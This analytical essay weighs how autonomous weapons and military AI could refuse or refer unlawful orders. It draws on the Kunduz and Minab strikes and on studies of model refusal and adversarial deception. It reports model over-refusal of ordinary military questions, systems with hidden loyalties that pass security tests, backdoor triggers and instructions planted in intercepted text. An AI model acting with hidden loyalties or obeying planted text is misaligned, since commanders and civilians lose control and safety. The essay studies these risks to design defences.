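*Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) defines *agentic refusal* as a computer system rejecting or departing from an instruction to stay aligned with a higher goal. The definition covers both a chatbot that declines to count to a million and a weapon that aborts a strike because civilians are nearby. Commanders need finer distinctions because some forms of noncompliance leave them with more control than others.

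Suppose an officer orders a drone to strike a building that the drone's map lists as a clinic. The officer has a recent report that the enemy has moved the patients out and is firing from the roof.

| Response | What the drone does | What the officer can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Reports the conflict with the map and attacks unless someone stops it | Cancel the strike | Nobody reads the warning in time. |
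| Hold | Waits until a person resolves the doubt | Confirm or cancel the strike | The officer confirms an unlawful order. |
| Refer | Waits and sends the order to a different officer | Supply the report and wait for a ruling | The reply comes too late or the link fails. |
| Refuse | Rejects the order, with no override | Use another weapon or give up the strike | The map is wrong and nobody can correct the drone. |

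Grimal and Pollard propose three grades of refusal. In *passive refusal*, the system tells the officer what it has found and will still accept a similar order. In *active refusal*, it rejects the order outright but still allows similar ones. In *preventative refusal*, it also blocks similar orders in future. A mistaken preventative refusal would be the most harmful, because a single wrong map entry could stop a unit from attacking a whole class of targets.

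A simple hold is a good response to an honest mistake, since an officer who learns about the clinic will usually want to check. It does little against an officer who means to commit a crime, because that officer can confirm the order. In that case it is better to refer the order to a second officer who does not answer to the first. A military legal adviser or a duty officer in another headquarters could review it.

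Referral takes time and a working link, so armed forces have to decide before deployment which defensive orders never go to referral.

### How many lawful orders would it stop?

Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even an accurate detector can flag more lawful orders than unlawful ones. If a force issues 10,000 strike orders, 10 of them unlawful, a detector that catches 95% of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones would flag about 200 lawful orders and 9 or 10 unlawful ones.

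- Unlawful orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Lawful orders flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 199.8) = 4.5%

The detector therefore flags about 10 unlawful orders and 200 lawful ones. If every flag led to a flat refusal, commanders would lose about 21 lawful strikes for each crime prevented. They would probably look for ways to switch the system off.

Even at that ratio, flat refusal would be worthwhile if carrying out an unlawful order did more than 21 times as much harm as refusing a lawful one. A massacre would easily meet that condition, but a strike that slightly exceeds the limits of proportionality might not, particularly if the refused orders include fire support for troops under attack.

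Referral avoids most of this trade-off. An officer reviews the same 9.5 unlawful orders, and the 200 lawful ones are delayed instead of refused. At 15 minutes each, the 209 reviews would take about 52 hours over the campaign. Some unlawful orders would still get through, because a reviewer who sees 21 false alarms for every real one may start approving orders by habit. If the reviewer wrongly approved one unlawful order in five, the system would stop 7.6 of the 10.

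The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Unlawful orders in 10,000 | Caught | Lawful orders wrongly flagged | Unlawful orders flagged | Lawful orders flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad detector | 10 | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Same detector in a force that commits more crimes | 100 | 95% | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Narrow detector for obvious crimes only | 10 | 60% | 0.05% | 6 | 5 | 55% |

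The narrow detector misses four of the ten unlawful orders but hardly interferes with lawful ones. Similarly, the manifest illegality test lets soldiers obey in doubtful cases and requires them to refuse only where a mistake is unlikely. A machine could use both detectors, refusing outright to commit a short list of obvious crimes, such as killing prisoners, and referring any other order that looks wrong for review.

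Real errors would be spread unevenly across 10,000 orders and would probably cluster in cities, where troops fight close to civilians and a delay can be fatal. An enemy might also learn what triggers a refusal and provoke one.

### How language models respond to military requests

No published test provides both error rates required for this calculation. Researchers have mostly studied either whether language models refuse too much or whether they refuse unlawful requests, not both on comparable orders.

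*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) studied excessive refusal. U.S. Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then checked whether the reply was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

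| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The remaining replies were evasive, blank or admitted ignorance. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank 12.8% of the time, probably because of a separate filter that a military customer could have removed. One version of Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

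These rates are a poor measure of how often models refuse ordinary military questions, because the veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals. The company behind the study, EdgeRunner AI, sells military models and argues that they should never refuse a legitimate query. More importantly, the test had no matching set of unlawful requests, so a model that answered everything, including a request for help with a war crime, would have got a perfect score.

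In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested whether eight leading models would refuse prompts that explicitly violated IHL, including unlawful targeting orders, and how clearly they explained their refusals. Most models refused, though some were clearer and more consistent than others.

That result is encouraging, but it covers only explicit violations. A real order is more likely to contain coordinates and a target type than a statement that the target is a school. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* similarly argues that refusal of explicit violations may be a poor guide to how a model behaves over a series of less obvious decisions.

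The planning test by Li and colleagues suggests how well models find legal problems on their own. Models that mentioned more of the legal constraints in a scenario also complied with more of them. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 90.4% of the constraints, while Llama-3.2-3B identified 25.4%. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have protected status. A model can't refuse an order on legal grounds it hasn't identified, so asking a model that misses such constraints to check its own plan would probably add little.

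In the same test, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the 136 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, and the three small models refused 1.5% or fewer. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was comparable. This suggests that the models were reacting more to the political sensitivity of the subject than to the legality of the plan.

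Across the nine models in Li and colleagues' study, those that refused more also tended to comply more, with a correlation of about 0.7, so the study's conclusion that refusal and compliance are completely unrelated is too strong. The correlation may only reflect that developers of large commercial models work harder on both. Among those commercial models, however, the one that refused most was not the one that complied best, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of legal judgement.

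*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a civilian study, found a related weakness. It asked models to help people get around rules that did not deserve obedience because the authority behind them was illegitimate, the rules were unjust or absurd, or the case called for an exception. Models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. They engaged with the reason the rule should not apply in 57.5% of cases, but this did not make them willing to help.

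Breaking a bad rule is different from disobeying an unlawful order. Still, the study shows that a model can discuss whether an authority is legitimate without the discussion affecting its actions. If military models behave the same way, they might follow whoever wrote the latest rule, which would be dangerous if that person had seized power illegally.

Models released since then may do better. A more useful test would give each model pairs of orders that differ in one fact that makes one order lawful and the other unlawful, such as whether a wounded soldier is still shooting. The test would measure how often the model refuses lawful orders and how often it obeys unlawful ones, and a force could then put its own numbers into the calculation.

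### The freedom not to fire

Even a machine that refused every unlawful order would carry out lawful ones that a person might refuse. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, partly because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons while assuming, for the sake of argument, that machines could follow international humanitarian law better than soldiers do. It argues that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Soldiers and commanders decide how much of the permitted force to use, and they sometimes spare lawful targets. An autonomous weapon may instead use force to the full extent the law allows every time.

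Some writers connect the choice to refuse an order with human dignity. In their view, having that choice makes a soldier more than a part in a machine, and it lets the person under attack hope that someone will relent, even on a whim. That possibility disappears once a weapon selects a target and fires when no person can intervene.

Heller (2023) objects that arguments based on the humanity of soldiers assume an idealised person who sees the battlefield accurately and thinks rationally. Real soldiers also get frightened, angry and tired, and some murder civilians. A comparison that credits human soldiers with compassion must also include the times when they lack it.

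Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending choice itself, not compassion. That avoids part of Heller's objection but makes the benefit harder to see. A civilian would have little reason to prefer a soldier with free choice to a machine if the soldier were more likely to kill her. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

They also concede that designers might build weapons that sometimes hold fire when the law would allow an attack, although few states seem to be planning any. ROE could provide some of that restraint, for instance by forbidding attacks on fleeing soldiers. But no drafter would have thought of the man with the trousers, and a weapon that spared him because of a rule would still be following a script.

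The argument is most convincing for weapons that hunt people at close range. It is much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles, since its targets are not people. It is also weaker for artillery, whose crews may never see the people they hit, although someone in the chain of command can still call off the fire. The paper treats AI that only recommends targets differently, because a person still decides whether to attack.

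### Law-following AI

The most ambitious proposal for machine refusal comes from lawyers considering government as a whole. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes work should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and be loyal to their users only within those limits. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that a law-following agent must also avoid illegal ways of carrying out a lawful order.

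Under the proposal, the agent would read the law in ordinary language, look up changes and consult human lawyers in difficult cases. In older ideas about putting law into code, programmers would translate a few rules into fixed tests. O'Keefe and colleagues think current models already reason about legal texts well enough to make the proposal a realistic aim, though they are mainly concerned with future agents that match human experts at any task done on a computer.

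The proposal would impose legal duties directly on AI agents. The usual alternative, making the people who build or use an agent pay for the harm it does, works poorly in government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A design requirement takes effect before any harm occurs, while a court may not hear the case until years afterward.

Without such a requirement, governments might acquire what O'Keefe and colleagues call *AI henchmen*, agents loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six, a naval special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. The sailors would have a legal duty to disobey, whether or not the president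 could be prosecuted, but an AI henchman would have no such duty and no fear of prison.

Existing law can be hard to apply to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many legal rules depend on human concepts such as intent. For example, whether a strike on a bridge is a war crime may depend on what the commander knew about the refugees on it, which a drone can't determine from coordinates alone. An agent could still recognise an order to shoot prisoners as a crime, so this problem is another reason to reserve flat refusal for obvious crimes.

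### Coups without soldiers

People who want to seize power by force have always needed others to help them. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

Weapons that always obey could remove this check. Robohub's *Stopping killer robots and other future threats* (2015), which reposted a passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contains an early version of this argument, warning that tyrants could turn autonomous weapons on their own people when human soldiers refused to act.

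In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so would no longer need anyone's support. They also worry that a system could pass its security tests and later obey someone to whom it is secretly loyal, and that a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Among other remedies, they recommend inspecting systems for hidden loyalties and buying critical AI from several independent suppliers.

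Soldiers have stopped some coups, but they also carry out most of them. A force of machines that reliably refused to take part in a coup might therefore be safer than a human army, while a force that obeyed one person would be much more dangerous. The risk depends more on who controls the machines' instructions and training than on whether the weapons are autonomous.

An AI system's ability to refuse unlawful orders gives no protection if the people planning a coup can remove it. A president who can order a strike should not also be able to change the model that judges whether the strike is lawful. Requiring signatures from separate institutions for changes to that model, as for other sensitive updates, would make tampering harder.

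Unlike most battlefield crimes, a coup can also make it unclear who has lawful command. Two people may both claim to be the lawful president, and both may have valid codes. An AI system should not have to settle that dispute by weighing each side's arguments. A simpler rule would bar armed systems from using force inside their own country unless two independent authorities, such as the defence minister and a court, approve it. This could delay the response to a real attack, so the rule would need an exception for clear cases such as incoming missiles.

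Sending a suspicious order up the chain of command would not help in a coup, because the person at the top may be the one giving the order. A referral has to reach someone the president cannot simply dismiss or overrule.

### Whose version of the law?

Designers have to decide which rules a machine will treat as law, and states disagree about those rules as well as about the duty to disobey. Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one whose attack is likely to cause the least civilian harm. According to Grimal and Pollard, the United States does not accept this as customary law. If two radars were equally useful to the enemy and one stood beside a village, a German weapon ordered to attack that one first might refuse, while an American weapon would follow the order.

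A government that writes its own list of unlawful orders can leave out the crimes it wants to commit, as the dispute over torture shows. If a company writes the list, its engineers decide what an elected government may do in war. The question of who should write the list became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's limits on military use. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes that clash as a dispute over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for machines.

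Limiting refusals to a short list of crimes that almost every state already recognises would avoid much of this disagreement. Killing prisoners, deliberately attacking civilians and torture would all qualify. Military lawyers could approve the wording, and a legislature or court could check it. The machine would still refer disputed questions to people, so it would not have to apply one country's position.

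### Who answers for a refusal?

Holland Michel raises a different objection, which applies even if the machine is right. He argues that preventing someone from breaking the law is not the same as enabling that person to follow it. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a crowded market and the drone refuses. Nobody dies, but the commander has not chosen to obey the law. He calls the result "some third thing", not quite compliance or non-compliance. He says that the more explicitly designers build legal rules into the refusal, the weaker the person's own capacity to comply becomes.

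Holland Michel does not deny that when a weapon refuses an unlawful order, the practical outcome may be the same as if the commander had obeyed the law. His argument is more worrying as a prediction about habits. Commanders who expect a machine to catch their mistakes may check less carefully, and the weapon will then fail to catch some unlawful orders that a more careful officer would never have given. Armed forces could limit this effect by investigating each correct refusal, as airlines investigate near misses.

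The duty to disobey also remains with the people who work with the machine. Walker-Munro argues that soldiers need enough information to question an autonomous system's output, and that they should check its data against other sources, such as satellite images or observers on the ground. A system that has been reliable in the past can still make a bad recommendation.

Under the defence of superior orders, Australian law excuses a soldier who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that an order was unlawful. If a machine checks every order, an accused soldier may argue that it was reasonable to trust an order the machine had let through. That might be a fair defence if the intelligence behind the order had a hidden fault. It should fail if the order was to shoot prisoners, because any ordinary person could see that this was a crime without the machine's help.

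## Checking for contradictions before firing

A soldier can refuse an unlawful order only after noticing that something is wrong. Nobody appears to have set out to commit a crime in two of the worst American targeting mistakes of recent years, the strikes on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. In both cases, available facts contradicted what the attackers believed about the target, but nobody compared them in time. Software can make this comparison quickly, but its designers have to decide which facts it compares and what happens when they conflict.

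### What a system can compare

| Comparison | Example of a mismatch | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The order against the ROE and the commander's purpose | The order is to crater a road that the commander wants open for a relief convoy. | Ask the commander. |
| One sensor against another | The camera software reports an army truck, but a thermal image shows 30 people packed in the back. | Look again from another angle. |
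| The target file against a current view | The file says "barracks", but this week's satellite image shows a playground. | Hold and send both to an analyst. |
| The aim point against the no-strike list | The coordinates fall inside a hospital compound. | Hold and refer the case to an officer with authority over protected sites. |

Positions are the easiest thing to compare. Suppose the coordinates in an order are typically off by 20 metres and the weapon's measurement of the target's position by 15 metres. If the two errors are independent, the typical gap between the positions is √(20² + 15²) = 25 metres. A gap of 300 metres is 12 times that, so the weapon's sensor is probably faulty or pointed at the wrong building.

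Comparing sensors is harder because both have to observe the same object at the same moment. A truck at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in ten seconds, so a camera frame that is ten seconds older than a radar return may show a different truck. A target file also needs a date, because an hour-old report of a missile launcher may already be useless, even though a year-old description of a bridge is probably still right.

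The commander's purpose is the hardest to check because it is written in ordinary language. Only a person or a language model could detect that cratering the road would defeat that purpose.

Designers also have to prevent the software from hiding contradictions by averaging scores. If three sources give a 95%, 95% and 20% chance that a building is military, the average is 70%, which looks like moderate confidence. But the low score may come from the only source that detected a playground at the site. A separate test for large gaps between sources would catch the disagreement.

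### What a hold should do

Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, describe systems that look for civilians passing through an area and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack when they detect a risk. The pause is useful only if something then resolves the doubt. A workable sequence would be:

1. The system stops the attack on that target and records which two facts disagree.
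2. It gathers more data, for instance by making another pass or requesting a newer image.
3. If the new data resolve the conflict, it runs every check again, because the situation may have changed during the delay.
4. If the conflict remains, it asks a person who has the authority to decide and access to information the system lacks.
5. If nobody answers before the time limit, the attack doesn't happen.

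The message to that person should state the contradiction itself, for example "File from 2013: naval base. Image from this month: playground", because an officer can't tell from "confidence 71%" what to investigate. It also helps to send the question to someone who did not build the target file, since its author will tend to consult the same records again.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Two sources that agree are better than one only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose a commander starts with even odds that a building is military. A source reports that it is, and that source is nine times as likely to say so about a military building as about a civilian one. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. A second, independent source of the same quality multiplies them again:

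1 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%

If the second source copied the first, its report adds no evidence. The odds are still 9 to 1, so the chance that the building is civilian is 10%, not 1.2%. A commander who mistakes the copy for independent confirmation underestimates that risk by a factor of about eight.

Partial copying weakens the second source's evidence nearly as much as full copying. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time, but the second repeats the first in half of all cases and makes an independent observation in the rest. When the first reports "military", the second will agree 95% of the time if that is correct and 55% of the time if it is not. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.55 = 1.73, to about 15.5 to 1.

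The same method shows how much weight to give a contradiction. If a playground is 100 times as likely to appear beside a civilian building as beside a military one, seeing one reduces the odds that the building is military from 81:1 to 0.81:1. The building is now slightly more likely to be civilian, despite two independent reports that it is military.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how agreement between his sources misled him as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. If three independent sources had each favoured an enemy presence by 9 to 1, together they would have favoured it by 729 to 1. But the snipers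 and gunners were probably watching the same movement, and anyone who knew about the intercepts would have expected it to be hostile. Ramos opposes letting machines decide to kill, but thinks an AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

Software can guard against false confirmation by recording where each claim came from, so that two entries that trace back to one intelligence report count once. This is difficult because analysts often summarise earlier reports without citing them, and a summary of a summary can look like a new observation. Two AI models trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes, even if different companies built them. An enemy can also create false agreement by showing the same decoy to every sensor.

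### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about 29 minutes on a trauma hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity. MSF counted 42 dead. The fullest official accounts are a public summary that General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, gave in November 2015 and the investigation that U.S. Central Command released in April 2016.

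The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The gunship's crew had taken off early, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, to help troops they believed were under fire. An electronic failure in flight then cut off the aircraft's video link and messaging, so nobody could send them the list.

The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, where their targeting systems were less accurate. Afghan forces had supplied the correct coordinates for the headquarters, but when the crew entered them, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the headquarters. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted a description the Afghans had passed on, and found the hospital. The American commander on the ground could not see either building.

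Several facts then contradicted that choice. The building was not at the coordinates, and the crew saw no hostile activity there. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its system pointed correctly to the intelligence headquarters, but the crew stayed with the building that matched the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. The hospital was on the no-strike list that the headquarters had, but nobody noticed the match.

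MSF called an American officer at Bagram 12 minutes into the attack. The headquarters and the ground commander took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

A lookup at Bagram would have found the hospital in well under a second. A distance check on the aircraft would also have shown that the crew were aiming far from the ordered coordinates, but they might have overridden it because they had reason to distrust their sensors after moving away. The stronger warning came when the sensors recovered and pointed somewhere else. A system that repeated the comparison whenever its data improved would have raised the alarm again then. The system should also have treated the missing no-strike list as an unresolved check and required the crew to get clearance from someone who had the list.

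The investigation concluded that some of those involved broke the ROE and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because they did not know the building was a hospital. MSF disputed that conclusion and called for an independent inquiry. Sixteen people received administrative punishments.

### Minab, 2026

In Kunduz, the target's coordinates were correct, but the crew attacked the wrong building. In Minab, the missiles appear to have hit what the planners aimed at, but the target file was wrong.

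On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least two missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. Less than half an hour earlier, the school had begun calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Munitions specialists identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran is known to have.

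The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base by 2016. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The target list described the building as a factory, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

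Much of the contradicting evidence was public. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls. Reuters found that the school had an entry in a local business directory and a website with years of photographs of its pupils. Anyone who compared the file with a recent image would have had good reason to stop.

Accounts of why nobody did so rely mostly on unnamed officials:

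- Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
- Targeters missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, partly because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.
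- Reviewers normally look over each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked.

Semafor's sources suggest that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, whereas CNN's sources describe explicit warnings. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers and the officials who dismissed the warnings were different people. In either case, the review added little independent evidence if it started from the same outdated file. An officer might have seen a database entry, a set of coordinates and a reviewer's approval, and treated them as three separate pieces of evidence when they all came from one obsolete observation.

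Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly work from outdated imagery, but that an image should only be the first step in checking a target. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut by 90% the teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The cuts make a missed check more likely, though no published finding connects them to this strike.

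A school is a civilian building, and being beside a base does not make it a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires. The school was easy to find online, which supports that argument because checking would have taken little effort.

The full official findings are still unpublished. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike but did not accept responsibility, and President Donald Trump has blamed Iran. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. In July they demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran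 school strike*). Airwars's record, last updated in October 2026, still lists the American position as "under investigation".

### What is known about AI's part in Minab

The Pentagon used AI heavily in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

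Officials told The New York Times that targeting the school was probably a common kind of human error, not a failure of new technology. Semafor's sources also blame people. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target, despite early speculation about Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military was using alongside Maven.

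The best-supported account is therefore that some people kept an obsolete record and others failed to check it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven raised the school's priority or whether the faster pace it allowed left less time for review. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, which would have strained reviewers with or without AI.

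AI might have prevented the strike if the military had used it differently. In the procedure Semafor describes, software compares old and new images only after a person has noticed an anomaly. But the person may miss an anomaly because nobody has compared the images. It would be safer to compare images automatically for every old target file, and to hold any target whose surroundings had changed.

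Some targeting experts want a similar check against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Those maps contain mistakes too, but a wrong entry would lead only to a review. For the same reason, the software used for checking wouldn't need to be especially accurate. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Software with that accuracy would be a poor replacement for an analyst. Today's is probably better, but even the old version could have been useful for flagging images for an analyst to check.

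### How strict the checks should be

A system that holds fire at the slightest discrepancy will stop many sound attacks, but if it holds fire only at glaring discrepancies, it will let some wrongful attacks through. Suppose a force proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which are actually civilian sites. Suppose also that each review takes half an hour and reviewers are always right. The rates below are invented.

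| Hold when the discrepancy is | Civilian sites held | Civilian sites attacked | Military targets held | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or greater | 19 | 1 | 294 | 157 hours |
| Clear or greater | 16 | 4 | 78 | 47 hours |
| Glaring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 hours |

The force can still strike some targets after a hold. If a third of the military targets escape during the review, the force misses 98 targets under the strictest setting, 26 under the middle one and 3 under the loosest. Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one means the force misses 72 fewer targets but destroys three more civilian sites, a rate of 24 targets per site. Moving from the middle to the loosest means it misses 23 fewer targets but destroys six more sites, or about four targets per site. A commander willing to give up to ten targets to spare one civilian site would choose the middle setting.

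A fixed target such as a naval base, by contrast, will still be there after a half-hour review, so the strictest setting takes only analysts' time. At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, that setting would produce roughly 106 holds a day. Reviewing them would take about 53 hours, or seven analysts working eight-hour shifts. Even if the real figure were several times higher, the expense would be small compared with the cost of the campaign. Forces should therefore set the threshold by type of target, with strict checks for buildings chosen days ahead and looser ones for mobile launchers.

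### Do language models give consistent answers?

A language model could compare an order with the commander's stated purpose, but its answer is of little use if it changes each time someone asks. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested the consistency of five models. Each received the same description of a crisis over a disputed territory and recommended what to do in free text, without a list of options. The experimenters repeated the question at the models' default setting for randomness and calculated an inconsistency score, which was designed to measure differences in meaning and ignore differences in wording.

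All five models were far more inconsistent than rephrasing could explain. The most inconsistent set of answers scored 0.73. The paper illustrates that score with a pair of recommendations, one of which was to continue military aid to the territory but send no more troops for now. Answers became more consistent when the scenario continued with a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable ways to respond. That is mildly encouraging for target checks, which ask much narrower questions than how to respond to a crisis.

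The models' answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. The researchers tested this by rewording the prompts without changing their meaning. For most of the models, rewording changed the answers more than the randomness had. Two officers who describe the same building in slightly different words could therefore get different advice.

Newer models did better in the experiment. GPT-4, from 2023, was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, were the most. Developers have since replaced all five models, and the successors are probably more consistent. But Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score dropped sharply when Li and colleagues removed sentences from its scenarios, which suggests that recent models still depend heavily on how much a description includes. A force would have to repeat the consistency test on the version it meant to use, with its own target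 files.

Inconsistent answers can also serve as a warning. A system could ask a model the same question five times and hold fire unless all the answers agree. If the model calls an ambiguous building military 80% of the time, all five answers will agree in 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 33% of cases, so the system will hold fire in the other 67%. But if an outdated file convincingly describes a school as a naval base, the model might answer "military" 99% of the time, and the system would hold fire in only 5% of cases. A new satellite image could correct the file, but asking again cannot, because every answer draws on that same file.

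## Resisting deception by an adversary

Old files and copied reports mislead a weapon by accident, but an enemy can do so deliberately by working out how it recognises targets and giving it something it will misread. A deceived weapon may attack the wrong thing, overlook a real target, or hold fire when it is permitted to shoot.

### Where deception enters

| Entry point | Example | Useful defences | What can still get through |
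|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | A dummy tank, or a pattern on a real tank that camera software misreads | Different kinds of sensor, training on hostile examples | A decoy that looks right to every sensor |
| The signals | A false satellite position, or an aircraft broadcasting a false identity | Comparison with onboard instruments and radar | A false position that shifts slowly |
| The training data and the model | Mislabelled images, or a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour | Records of origin, independent checks, inspection | A trigger that no tester tries |
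| The text a language model reads | An instruction planted in an intercepted message | Keeping outside text away from anything that can issue commands | A lie presented as a fact |

An adversary can also target the people who work with the system. *DASH* (2025), a design for teams of analysts, AI agents and ground robots, lists the manipulation of analysts as a threat alongside false sensor data and tampered models.

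Some ways of deceiving an AI-enabled weapon take little skill. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that military AI can fail abruptly outside the conditions it was trained on, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An enemy who knew of this weakness could exploit it by moving its vehicles.

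### GARD and the printed patches

The largest public effort against this kind of deception was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said that an attacker who knows the algorithm can sometimes design a sticker, called an *adversarial patch*, that makes software overlook a tank or label it a school bus.

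According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. The programme aimed to find defences against broad categories of attack, test them in realistic scenarios, and develop a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable. It produced a free toolbox for developers and a free platform for testers. DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down in 2024.

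GARD made less progress on theory. About a year before it ended, its manager, Bruce Draper, said in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but AI had no equivalent measure. Draper also did not expect any defence to stay perfect forever, and said making a system more robust slightly reduces its accuracy.

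GARD also released a set of photographs that shows how much an attack can weaken outside the laboratory. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches designed to make software report objects that weren't there. Twenty volunteers photographed them in public places, producing 1,011 pictures. Patches designed for one detector made it report the intended object 50% of the time when inserted digitally into images, but only 17% of the time in the real photographs. The patches still caused some false detection in 43% of the photographs, compared with 89% of the digital images.

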